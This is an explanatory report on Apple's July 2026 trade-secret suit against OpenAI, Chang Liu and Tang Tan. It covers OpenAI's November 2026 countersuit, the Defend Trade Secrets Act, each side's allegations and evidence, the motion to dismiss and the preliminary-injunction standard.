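# OpenAI's November 2026 countersuit against Apple

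## The two companies, the court case and the law behind it

On 27 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, countersued Apple, the maker of the iPhone, in the federal court in San Jose, California. Apple had sued OpenAI in July, accusing it of using former Apple employees to obtain secrets about Apple's hardware. OpenAI alleges that Apple obtained OpenAI's secrets through an employee who left OpenAI and returned to Apple, and that Apple pressured suppliers the two companies share, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*, an AFP report. It also alleges that Apple's employment practices "trap" staff and keep them from working on competitors' technology, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). An Apple spokesperson called the filing "a transparent attempt to distract"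 from Apple's own case. No judge or jury has ruled on either company's claims.

Apple and OpenAI are also business partners, because Apple builds ChatGPT into its products. Apple (2026) states in its complaint that the agreement for this integration is not at issue. The dispute is about hardware: circuit boards, batteries, metal finishes and the factories that make them. OpenAI is developing its first consumer devices, and told the court that these devices threaten to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf."

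### The parties

Apple sued two people and three corporate entities. Chang Liu, whose name comes first in the case title, is an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone at Apple for eight years before leaving for OpenAI in January 2026. Tang Yew Tan, usually called Tang Tan, spent twenty-four years at Apple and rose to vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

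Two of the corporate defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, are part of OpenAI. The foundation is a nonprofit, and the group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The remaining defendant is io Products, a hardware company that Tan and other former Apple executives founded in 2024. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io. Apple and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler put the price at about $6.5 billion, while Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* puts it at $6.4 billion. Apple argues that io and OpenAI are really one business, and that io, if left out of the suit, could set up another shell company and keep using Apple's information.

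Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, also co-founded io and is the best-known person associated with it, but he is not a defendant. Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a former colleague of Liu's who moved from Apple to OpenAI in April 2026, is not a defendant either, although Apple relies heavily on her messages with Liu as evidence. Apple says more than four hundred of its former employees work at OpenAI.

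### The case

The case's full title is Apple Inc. v. Chang Liu et al., and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) gives the case number as 5:26-cv-07078-EJD. The 5 stands for the San Jose division of the Northern District of California, 26 for the year, "cv" for a civil case, and EJD for the judge, Edward J. Davila.

The court first assigned the case at random to Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, but a magistrate judge can run an entire civil case only if every party consents. Apple declined, and in July the court reassigned the case to Davila, a district judge, as 9to5Mac's *Apple’s trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI reassigned to new judge* explains. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins handles disputes over discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. On 28 October Davila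 set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date* (Mendes, 2026). OpenAI filed its counterclaims a month after he set the date.

The main events run as follows.

- June 2024: Apple and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will come to the iPhone, iPad and Mac.
- May 2025: OpenAI announces the purchase of io.
- January 2026: Liu leaves Apple for OpenAI. In the same month Apple agrees to use Google's Gemini models for features such as Siri.
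- February 2026: Apple writes to OpenAI with concerns about its confidential information. Apple says it never got an answer.
- May 2026: OpenAI considers legal action over the way Apple has integrated ChatGPT, according to an unnamed source in The Star's *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026).
- 10 July 2026: Apple sues.
- 3 August 2026: Apple asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would restrain OpenAI until trial.
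- 5 August 2026: OpenAI files a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early on the ground that Apple's complaint, even if true, states no valid legal claim.
- 13 October 2026: Davila grants part of Apple's request for expedited discovery, which comes earlier than usual.
- 14 October 2026: OpenAI tells the court that a former employee took confidential files to Apple, and asks for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.
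- October 2026: OpenAI pledges not to use the information that Apple claims as trade secrets, after Davila says he is "highly likely" to bar its use until trial.
- 27 November 2026: OpenAI files its counterclaims and withdraws its motion to dismiss, without giving a reason.

Apple filed its suit on 10 July, the date in the court's stamp on every page of the complaint. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) wrongly dates the suit to June.

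### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires

Apple makes six claims. Two are for breach of contract, against Liu and Tan, who both signed confidentiality terms when Apple hired them. The other four are under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law that lets companies sue for misappropriation of their trade secrets. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and Apple meets this requirement because it sells phones worldwide.

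According to Lowenstein Sandler, Apple has to prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendants misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm.

Information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The measures need not be perfect. Apple lists signed agreements, code names, locked buildings and files open only to staff who need them. It also admits that a software bug let Liu reach its network folders after he had left. When OpenAI complains of Apple's "own sloppy procedures", a phrase Axios quotes from a court filing, it is disputing that Apple took reasonable measures, because a company that guards its information carelessly may have no trade secret to sue over.

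Misappropriation can occur through acquisition, disclosure or use. Acquisition means getting the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. The statute counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper, but expressly excludes reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and independent invention. Disclosure means passing the secret on without the owner's consent, and use includes relying on it in a circuit design or in talks with a factory. Both also depend on what the person knew or should have known about where the secret came from.

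Any one of these is enough, so a company that proves improper acquisition does not also have to prove that anyone used what they took. This matters in practice because a company can search its own servers and laptops but cannot see what a rival is doing. Apple writes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happens at OpenAI. If the law required proof of use, a company that caught someone copying its files might have to wait for a rival product to appear before it could sue.

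The rule helps OpenAI too. If OpenAI can show that the employee who returned to Apple took secret files by improper means, and that Apple acquired them and knew or should have known how they were obtained, it does not have to show that Apple used them to build anything. Both companies must still show that their material meets the statutory definition of a trade secret, and a "confidential" label alone is not enough. In case some of its material does not qualify, Apple argues that its employees' contracts still protect that material.

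JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* lists several remedies available to a company that wins. The court can issue an injunction. It can also award damages for the owner's losses and the other side's unfair gains, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish and which the statute caps at twice the ordinary damages. Apple wants OpenAI, io and Tan to stop using its information, return every copy, preserve the evidence and pay damages. It seeks only a preliminary injunction against Liu under the DTSA, because his employment contract has an arbitration clause with an exception for that kind of order.

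The injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the money, since Lowenstein Sandler thinks a broad one might force the company to pause or rework parts of its hardware program. But under the DTSA, an injunction cannot stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on that job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

### Skill and secret

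That limit exists because people cannot leave their experience behind when they change employers. Suppose an engineer works for a kettle maker for ten years. She learns how thin a steel base can be before it buckles, how to read a vibration trace, and which tests to run first. She can take these skills to a rival and start work on a quieter kettle immediately.

Her old employer also keeps a file, open to only six people, with the exact pattern of grooves that stops its kettles from rattling. The company found the pattern after two hundred failed trials, and it is a trade secret. If she copies the file on her last day to take it to the rival, she has acquired the secret improperly, even if she never opens it again. If she instead redraws the pattern from memory for her new employer, she has still disclosed the secret, because the law protects the information itself.

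The hard case is in between. She remembers no measurements, but when her new colleagues sketch a groove she saw fail, she tells them not to bother trying it. She would call this knowledge experience, but her old employer would say it paid for the two hundred trials that produced it.

Apple's list of trade secrets includes "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of which approaches it tried and rejected, and its knowledge of how to coordinate suppliers, vendors and internal teams as a whole. Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to answer that some of this is the general expertise of former employees, or something the suppliers could do anyway. That answer looks stronger against these broad categories than against particular documents. A downloaded file has a date, an author and perhaps a log entry, but it is much harder to say which parts of Tan's twenty-four years of experience belong to Apple.

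Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI's recruitment of hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, where state law lets people leave for a competitor. If employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, he added, "that is a problem for OpenAI". Apple partly agrees, writing that with so many of its former employees at OpenAI, it is no surprise that some know its secrets, but that it objects to OpenAI exploiting what they know.

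### Counterclaims, allegations and findings

A counterclaim is a claim that a defendant brings against the plaintiff within the same case, and "countersuit" is the everyday word for a set of them. OpenAI's counterclaims go to the same judge under the same case number, but OpenAI has to prove them and Apple has to defend against them. They do not cancel Apple's claims, so a jury could find that both companies took secrets, or that neither did.

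Under the federal rules, a defendant with a claim arising from the same events as the plaintiff's must generally raise it in the same case or lose it. The countersuit alone is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. A company with a real grievance would file, and so might one that wanted bargaining power.

The claims either side makes in such a filing are allegations. Lawyers need some basis for them, but they may include claims they expect to prove only after discovery, often with the words "on information and belief". Apple uses that phrase when it alleges that Liu used his access to Apple's network to download material for Peng before her interview at OpenAI. Apple may or may not be able to prove this. Even when a complaint quotes a message word for word, the accusing side chose that message and left out whatever came before and after it.

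A court makes a finding only after a judge or jury has weighed the evidence, and much of what it does before trial involves no findings about who took what. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. A discovery order lets one side look for proof. Bot Mutiny notes that Davila's order of 13 October gave Apple some of the records it wanted but did not decide its accusations. A preliminary injunction comes closer to a finding because the judge must estimate who is likely to win, but that estimate does not bind the jury. At trial, a company must persuade the jury that its claim is more likely true than not.

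## Apple's July 2026 suit and OpenAI's defence

Apple gathered most of its evidence from its own laptops, where several of the people it accuses had left messages, and from its servers' logs of file access. Apple can therefore quote some of these people at length in its 41-page complaint, but it has to infer most of what happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI at first said only that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*. It has replied in detail since August, answering some accusations much better than others.

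### Chang Liu and the network storage

Liu had signed Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement, which required him to return all work material when he left and to keep Apple's information confidential afterwards. His last day was 22 January 2026. Apple says he ignored its requests to schedule an exit interview, sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices. It also says he kept at least one Apple laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Peng, who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer." Apple says he planned to use it to open confidential files and discuss them with her that evening.

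Apple says that around 9 February Liu found he could still open its network storage, a cloud system that holds engineering files and project documents. Apple blames a rare authentication flaw that it did not know about and has since fixed. Liu wrote to Peng, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," and Peng replied, "I'm ready."

Apple alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of files over the following weeks, while he was designing hardware for OpenAI. One, a compilation of technical files, ran to more than a thousand pages. Another was a presentation on making and testing main logic boards, the central circuit boards in Apple's devices. It set out the testing steps, how to interpret the results, and which faults each piece of equipment can diagnose. Apple also accuses Liu of using Peng's work computer after he left, telling her how to copy files without "trouble with the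 security team", and moving their conversation to LINE, a private messaging app.

OpenAI replied that Liu was doing his former colleagues a favor. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, a post dated 3 August 2026, it published redacted text messages between Liu and Apple employees. In messages from Liu's last day at Apple, a colleague was copying his files onto a drive so that the team could keep using them. On 26 January, California time, the colleague asked about plans for a component and told Liu "you are the best. Even if you don't work here anymore." Liu answered the question. On 13 February, the colleague asked what Liu remembered about another technical matter and which engineer to ask. On 5 March, someone asked about a power circuit, and Liu directed the group to a diagram in "our team box folder". One person on that thread called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave, and another moved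 the discussion back inside Apple.

These messages help OpenAI somewhat, because they are hard to reconcile with Apple's description of strict, need-to-know secrecy. For six weeks Apple employees asked a competitor's engineer questions about their own projects, and in February the colleague appears to have sent Liu part of an Apple schematic.

Nobody in the published messages asks Liu to open Apple's storage himself or to download anything. The messages also have a gap between 30 January and 13 February. Apple dates the "LOL" message to that period, so none of the published requests explains why he was trying to get in that day. When he mentioned the folder in March, he could have been remembering it or looking at it.

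Apple makes a similar point in a brief quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*. It says that it never accused Liu of answering his former manager's questions, and that such a question "is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository".

OpenAI also replies that Apple often fails to cut off access when people leave, so that former employees can still reach Apple files "despite not wanting them or even being aware of them". Apple says that, according to its logs, the flaw affected only a few other people, none of whom appear to have taken anything. An expert who examines those logs should be able to establish how common the problem was. However common it was, the person who wrote "LOL, I found out I can access" the storage knew he had access, and OpenAI's post does not mention that message.

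### Job interviews

Apple says that Tan used job interviews with its employees to collect its secrets. He allegedly asked one candidate "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced product, referring to it by an internal code name. He allegedly told another to bring "some parts [she] worked on", such as batteries, main logic boards and shields (metal covers that block electrical interference). Apple also says that OpenAI interviewers asked for "Actual parts" for "show and tell", and that one candidate wrote that he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

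OpenAI also asked candidates for a slide presentation called a "Technical Deep Dive", on subjects such as how they chose components and worked with vendors. Apple says one of its employees took screenshots and downloaded files about a highly confidential project hours before an interview with Tan, who then asked about that project. Apple also says Liu told Peng how an earlier candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product, and which confidential material to study before her own interview.

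According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI says Tan followed industry-wide recruiting standards. It describes the parts as consumer products that are "widely available and in the public domain", and says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. BGR's *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit* finds the August post unconvincing on this subject because it mostly implies that a man who worked at Apple for so long would not harm it.

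Whether the parts revealed any secrets depends largely on whether they came from products already on sale. Anyone can buy an iPhone and study its battery, so a candidate who brings that battery to an interview reveals little, although she might reveal a secret by explaining why Apple's engineers chose it. A board from an unreleased phone could reveal more. The messages that Apple quotes do not establish where the parts came from. Apple argues that nobody needs "show and tell" for things anyone can buy, but an engineer might well bring a part from a released product to explain her contribution to it.

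OpenAI can also cite a June 2026 ruling from the same federal district, in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit against it by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Lin held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Another district judge's decision does not bind Davila, but most of the "Technical Deep Dive" request looks like the kind of question Lin's ruling allows.

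The question about an unannounced product is harder to defend on that ground, because any informative answer would have been confidential. OpenAI pointed the court to a website that lists Apple code names, which might explain how Tan could have known the name without inside information, but not why he asked about the plan. The screenshots are also awkward for OpenAI, but Apple would have to connect Tan to the candidate's decision to take them in order to hold him responsible.

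### Advice on leaving Apple

Apple says Tan had a copy of an internal document, marked "Need to Know", that contains instructions for managers on handling an employee's departure and describes Apple's security checks. OpenAI staff called the document "a checklist that Tang put together" and, according to Apple, shared it with recruits before they resigned.

Apple alleges that Tan and his colleagues also advised recruits not to tell Apple where they were going, because Apple might then remove them at once (the "dreaded walk out") instead of letting them work a normal two weeks' notice. They allegedly told recruits not to sign anything at the exit interview, and to tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something. Apple says that people leaving for OpenAI have recently begun to skip their notice period and ignore its security staff.

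OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's procedures. A list of what to return and when could serve that purpose. The alleged advice to conceal the new employer and sign nothing fits that purpose less well, although it also has innocent explanations. Staying at Apple for two more weeks brings more pay as well as continued access to files, and a person may have good reason not to sign a new document without legal advice.

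Apple uses this advice as evidence that OpenAI knew its recruits had something to hide, though none of it is misappropriation by itself. Even if a court decided that the document was not a trade secret, Tan could still have breached his contract, which barred him from taking any document containing Apple's proprietary information.

### The metal finish

Apple alleges that OpenAI and its associates had one of Apple's suppliers carry out Apple's metal-finishing process for OpenAI, after misleading the supplier into believing that Apple had agreed. Apple says it spent years developing the multi-step processes that give its products their look and feel, and that the supplier helps it with this work. The supplier's agreements with Apple forbid it to do the same confidential work for anyone else or to use certain facilities for other customers. Apple says Tan and other former executives knew about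 these restrictions.

If Apple can prove the allegation about the metal finish, it may do OpenAI more harm than the downloads. Liu could have opened files without his employer's knowledge, but whoever ordered the finish from a factory was presumably buying it for the business. The statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret, and Apple could point to an object made with its process.

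The public evidence is thin, however. Apple names neither the partner nor the person who misled it, gives no date, and quotes no message. It also hedges about who was responsible, saying OpenAI acted "on its own or with or through its partner io". Apple has reason to keep the partner's name and the process out of a public document, but an outsider has almost nothing to check. OpenAI did not mention the metal finish in its August post, as BGR pointed out, although its general denial that it has or wants any of Apple's trade secrets would cover that allegation.

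Apple says OpenAI also approached another supplier, which works with Apple on power, batteries and other things. OpenAI allegedly used Apple's internal terms to ask about particular components, and asked questions that "only Apple-insiders would know to ask". A former Apple engineer would naturally use the vocabulary of his old job when talking to a factory he already knew. To win on this point, Apple will have to show that the questions themselves relied on or revealed secret information.

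### More than 400 hires

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. OpenAI does not dispute the scale of the hiring and has used the figure against Apple, writing in a court filing that Apple bullies people who leave and "It is no wonder 400 of them chose new employment" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*).

Hiring on this scale is lawful, so Apple presents it as the background to a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level". It alleges that other employees leaving for OpenAI emailed confidential files, including engineering data and AI-related material, to their personal accounts at "OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". Acting for OpenAI's benefit is a very different accusation from acting on its instruction, because an employee might take files to impress a new boss who never asked for them.

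In *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, Forlini (2026) noticed the same unevenness across the whole complaint. Apple makes detailed allegations against Liu and Tan and supports them with messages, while its allegations against OpenAI as a company are broader. Apple would answer that it cannot yet see OpenAI's internal records. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), Apple said that after the suit became public, several former employees now at OpenAI contacted it about returning Apple devices they had kept. That is evidence that Liu's laptop was not a single oversight, but it also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that Apple is poor at collecting equipment from people who leave.

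Apple's two claims for breach of contract cover more conduct than its four claims under the DTSA, which require a trade secret. Liu promised to return "documents and materials of any kind pertaining to your work at Apple", so Apple could prove that he broke this promise by showing that he kept a work file, even if it contained no trade secret.

Apple also asks the court for legal fees, exemplary damages and a declaration that the defendants have no right to use its information. It asks for a reasonable royalty as an alternative to ordinary damages. A royalty would suit the case if OpenAI had used a secret but not yet sold any product with it.

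### The letter of February 2026

In its complaint, Apple says that it wrote to OpenAI in February, early in its investigation, to ask what precautions OpenAI was taking with Apple's information, and that "OpenAI never responded." OpenAI replied in its August post that Apple's lawyers had emailed the wrong person "after confusing two Asian last names", and published the emails.

On 23 February at 5:53 pm, Gabriel Gross, a partner at Apple's law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, sent an email addressed to "Mr. Chang". Che Chang is OpenAI's general counsel. The subject line was "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information", and Gross asked when Chang would be free to discuss an attached letter. About thirteen minutes later, Gross emailed again to thank Chang for a phone call that had not taken place. That evening Chang wrote to Apple's in-house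 lawyers, accused Gross of lying, and asked whether Gross really represented Apple.

Gross explained the next day that he had meant the second email for a Mr. Wang, who had just telephoned him. Wang was one of the former Apple employees Gross was contacting about retained files. Gross described only the second email as a mistake and said he had meant to send Chang "my email and letter from yesterday". A day later, one of Apple's in-house lawyers confirmed that Weil represented the company and invited Chang to send the firm any further questions.

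So the first email reached the right person, and OpenAI's summary of it is misleading. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) likewise accuses OpenAI of "hanging on to" a single misdirected message. OpenAI also quotes Apple out of context when it says that Apple "told us that they were 'resolving any issues'". In the email, Gross uses those words about Wang, who had offered to cooperate.

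Apple's account has gaps as well. Chang did respond within hours, but only to question Gross's honesty. Apple then seems to have let the matter drop for four and a half months, which is odd for a company that believed a rival was taking its secrets. It is also unclear what Chang received. Beneath the first email, OpenAI lists three exhibits and an attachment that, judging by its file name, is a letter to Wang. If that list belongs to the first email, Chang may have been sent a letter about one man's files. But Gross says in the second email, which was meant for Wang, that he is re-sending a letter with three attachments, so the list may belong to that email instead.

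The letter matters because liability under the DTSA can depend on what a company knew or had reason to know. Apple alleges that Liu was still using its files in March. If Apple had already warned OpenAI's general counsel in the letter that former employees were keeping confidential material, OpenAI would find it harder to claim it had no reason to look. OpenAI says Apple never raised the lawsuit's specific allegations at that time, and the text of the letter would show how much Apple did raise.

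### The motion to dismiss

In its motion to dismiss, filed on 5 August, OpenAI applied Apple's phrase "rotten to its core" to the complaint and accused Apple of suing "to make up for its shortcomings in the market for talent". According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI argued that Apple had not shown that it owned a protectable trade secret, had not described conduct that plausibly amounted to misappropriation, and had not plausibly alleged any injury or continuing harm.

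OpenAI argued that the alleged secrets were not specific, protectable information, as MLex reported in *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case 'rotten to its core'* (2026). It also said Apple had failed to identify any particular secret that candidates gave to Tan, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*. Defendants need such details because they cannot show that a secret was already public, or that their own engineers worked it out independently, until they know what the secret is. A plaintiff that stays vague can also look through its rival's documents before deciding which ideas to claim as its own.

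California deals with this problem by statute. Someone who sues under the state's trade secrets act must identify the secrets with reasonable particularity before starting discovery on them. Apple sued under the federal act, which has no such requirement. In Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech (2025) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Davila, refused to read California's rule into the DTSA. It held that whether a plaintiff has identified its secrets precisely enough is usually a question of fact, to be decided at summary judgment or trial. (At summary judgment, a judge decides an issue without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to resolve.)

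Apple relied on Quintara in the 32-page brief it filed on 19 August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). The decision makes OpenAI's argument hard to win at this stage. But the Ninth Circuit was reviewing a dispute that arose during discovery, and Apple's complaint must still contain enough facts to make it plausible that a trade secret exists.

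Apple's complaint meets that test more easily for some alleged secrets than for others. The logic-board presentation is a single file with definite contents, but Apple also lists five broad categories of secrets that together cover most of a hardware company's work, from circuit design to logistics. Apple will have to define those categories far more exactly before the case reaches a jury.

Apple also argued that describing the secrets in detail in a public filing would reveal them. This is a fair objection to publishing the details, but a weaker reason for withholding them from OpenAI's lawyers, because courts routinely let parties file such material under seal.

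OpenAI had attached Liu's text messages, the website of code names and a copy of its interview guide to its motion to dismiss. Apple objected that a judge decides such a motion on the complaint alone. It also pointed to OpenAI's statement that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible". Apple argued that under Ninth Circuit precedent a case goes forward when both sides offer plausible explanations, so OpenAI had in effect conceded that this one should.

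Apple came out ahead in this exchange, mainly because the rules at this stage favor the plaintiff. OpenAI's exhibits may help it more before a jury, which can weigh the two explanations.

OpenAI filed its last brief on the motion on 26 August and asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would stop Apple from bringing the same claims again. iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its arguments that Apple had not identified the secrets and had made implausible allegations.

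### The filings of 31 August

On 31 August, OpenAI filed a brief opposing Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, and Apple filed one on a separate matter. OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It said that any Apple documents Liu opened were "irrelevant" to his work at OpenAI, and that he had opened them "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes".

OpenAI also blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures", including allegedly encouraging staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work. The Next Web, in *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess”*, points out that in making this argument OpenAI does not deny that Apple's information ended up in personal accounts. OpenAI is offering an innocent explanation for why it was there. That explanation is fairly plausible for files that an employee's laptop copied to iCloud while he still worked at Apple,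 but much less so for files that Liu allegedly chose and downloaded after he had left.

For *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026), AppleInsider asked an attorney about OpenAI's claim that Apple guarded its secrets poorly, and concluded that the argument would probably go badly for OpenAI. Apple is unlikely to lose its trade secret rights over one software flaw in an otherwise guarded system. A long record of former employees with working access would do more damage to Apple's case.

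Apple filed a brief the same day to support its request for expedited discovery. By then, Apple had examined the MacBook that Liu kept, which his lawyers had handed over in August, about six weeks after Apple sued. Apple said the laptop contained "shocking evidence", which 9to5Mac describes in *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit*.

The most serious item is a confidential circuit schematic. Apple says Liu downloaded it and in March ran it through LTspice, a program that simulates circuits, on a Mac mini. That computer later synced with the MacBook through iCloud, leaving traces that Apple could find. Liu told people in messages that the simulation was for power conversion development work, according to MacRumors' report, which *New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes. If Apple has described these records fairly, they contradict OpenAI's statement that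 Liu opened Apple's files only for Apple's purposes, and they would be evidence that he used the files as well as acquired them. OpenAI could still answer that the simulation was another favor for an old colleague, or that nothing from it went into a product.

Liu also wrote that his AI "agent" had learned to run LTspice and review the results. Apple warns that feeding a secret to an AI system that learns from it "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses of the trade secret". That could happen if a company trained a model on the schematic. But Liu's message, as 9to5Mac reports it, is about an agent learning to operate a program, which the agent could have done by saving instructions that contained nothing about Apple's circuit. Apple has asked for the Mac mini, whose files may show what the agent kept.

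Apple also says that Liu "and others at OpenAI" were well aware that he could still reach Apple's cloud storage. This could matter because Apple needs to connect the company to what Liu did. The excerpt in 9to5Mac doesn't name the others. Peng would fit the description, since Liu told her about his access in February and she joined OpenAI in April. It would be much worse for OpenAI if a manager had known and done nothing.

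Headlines focused on Apple's accusation that evidence was destroyed. Apple says that after Liu learned of its internal investigation, he sent a colleague at OpenAI instructions for destroying evidence, and that she agreed to follow them. Gizmodo identifies the colleague as Peng and dates the exchange to June, before Apple sued. Gear Live, in *Apple Says an Ex-Engineer Took Circuit Schematics to OpenAI* (2026), adds that Liu allegedly told a coworker to "restore" Apple devices. People often reset a computer to its original state before returning it, so the word alone does not prove a cover-up. The instruction looks worse if Liu gave it when he did because he knew Apple was investigating him.

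Apple describes an exchange between two employees, but Welch and Axios both reported a much broader claim, that OpenAI itself "is actively destroying" evidence. To support that claim, Apple would need to show that OpenAI directed the destruction or failed to preserve evidence once it expected a lawsuit.

The last item is the weakest. Apple says that while at OpenAI, Liu referred to a tool and software packages with the same names as internal Apple engineering tools. Daring Fireball, in *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), quotes the whole allegation and infers that Apple found messages about the tool but no copy of it. Liu could have taken the software with him, or written something similar and given it the same name.

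### Agreed and disputed facts

A defendant that asks for dismissal argues as if the allegations were true, so OpenAI did not admit an allegation just by leaving it unchallenged in August. The middle column below therefore lists only facts that appear in both companies' accounts or in documents both rely on.

| Subject | Common ground | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Liu's laptop | He kept an Apple MacBook after leaving, and the defendants produced it in August. | Why he kept it, and whether he tried to have evidence destroyed. |
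| Apple's files | Liu opened Apple documents after his last day. | Whether he did so for Apple colleagues or for OpenAI, and whether he used a schematic in his new job. |
| Requests for help | Apple employees asked Liu technical questions after he had left. | Whether those requests explain his use of the network storage. |
| Interviews | Tan asked for Apple parts. | Whether the parts were confidential, and whether he was seeking secrets. |
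| Exit document | Tan had Apple's internal document on departures. | Whether he used it to help recruits follow Apple's procedures or avoid them. |
| February letter | Gross emailed Chang twice on 23 February, and the second email was meant for Wang. | Whether Apple gave OpenAI a proper warning. |
| Metal finish | None in public. | Whether a supplier used Apple's process for OpenAI, and whether anyone deceived it. |
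| Hiring | About 400 or more former Apple employees have joined OpenAI. | Whether OpenAI hired them partly to obtain Apple's secrets. |

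## What the court had ordered before the countersuit

On 16 October 2026, before OpenAI countersued, Judge Davila signed an order barring OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information. OpenAI consented to the order, so he did not have to decide whether it had used any. The order resulted from a motion Apple filed in August, after the two companies failed to settle the matter by letter.

### Apple's five demands

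After suing in July, Apple wrote to OpenAI that it "intended to move for preliminary injunctive relief" but would hold off if OpenAI agreed to five demands. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reports that Apple wanted OpenAI to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, halt any ongoing use or disclosure of it, and preserve all evidence. Apple also wanted OpenAI to allow forensic inspections of devices, cloud storage, email and workplace chat, and to search its own systems for anything of Apple's. According to Apple, OpenAI accepted the first three demands, but the companies could not agree on the inspections or the search.

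If OpenAI has no interest in Apple's information, as it maintains, a promise not to use it restricts OpenAI very little. An inspection would let an expert working for a competitor look through computers that may also hold OpenAI's unreleased designs. Without an inspection, though, Apple had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping such a promise.

In the motion it filed on 3 August, Apple asked Davila to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from "accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing" the disputed information, in the words of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). It also asked him to order the preservation of evidence, the inspections, and the recovery of any Apple information OpenAI still held. Apple told the court that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation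 at the organizational level", as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported. OpenAI called the request "completely unnecessary", saying it had none of Apple's trade secrets and did not want any.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008).

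Apple did not have to show that it would likely succeed on everything in its complaint. A strong case on one circuit schematic could support an order about that schematic, even if Apple's broader categories of secrets were still too vague.

Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot later compensate for. Apple argued that every day without an injunction let OpenAI "embed their knowledge of Apple's stolen information into its hardware development efforts", which would make the damage harder to undo. The argument has some merit because engineers cannot easily take an idea out of a design once later decisions depend on it. But Apple had written to OpenAI about former employees' files in February and did not ask for an injunction until August, and courts often treat a delay like that as a sign that the harm is not urgent.

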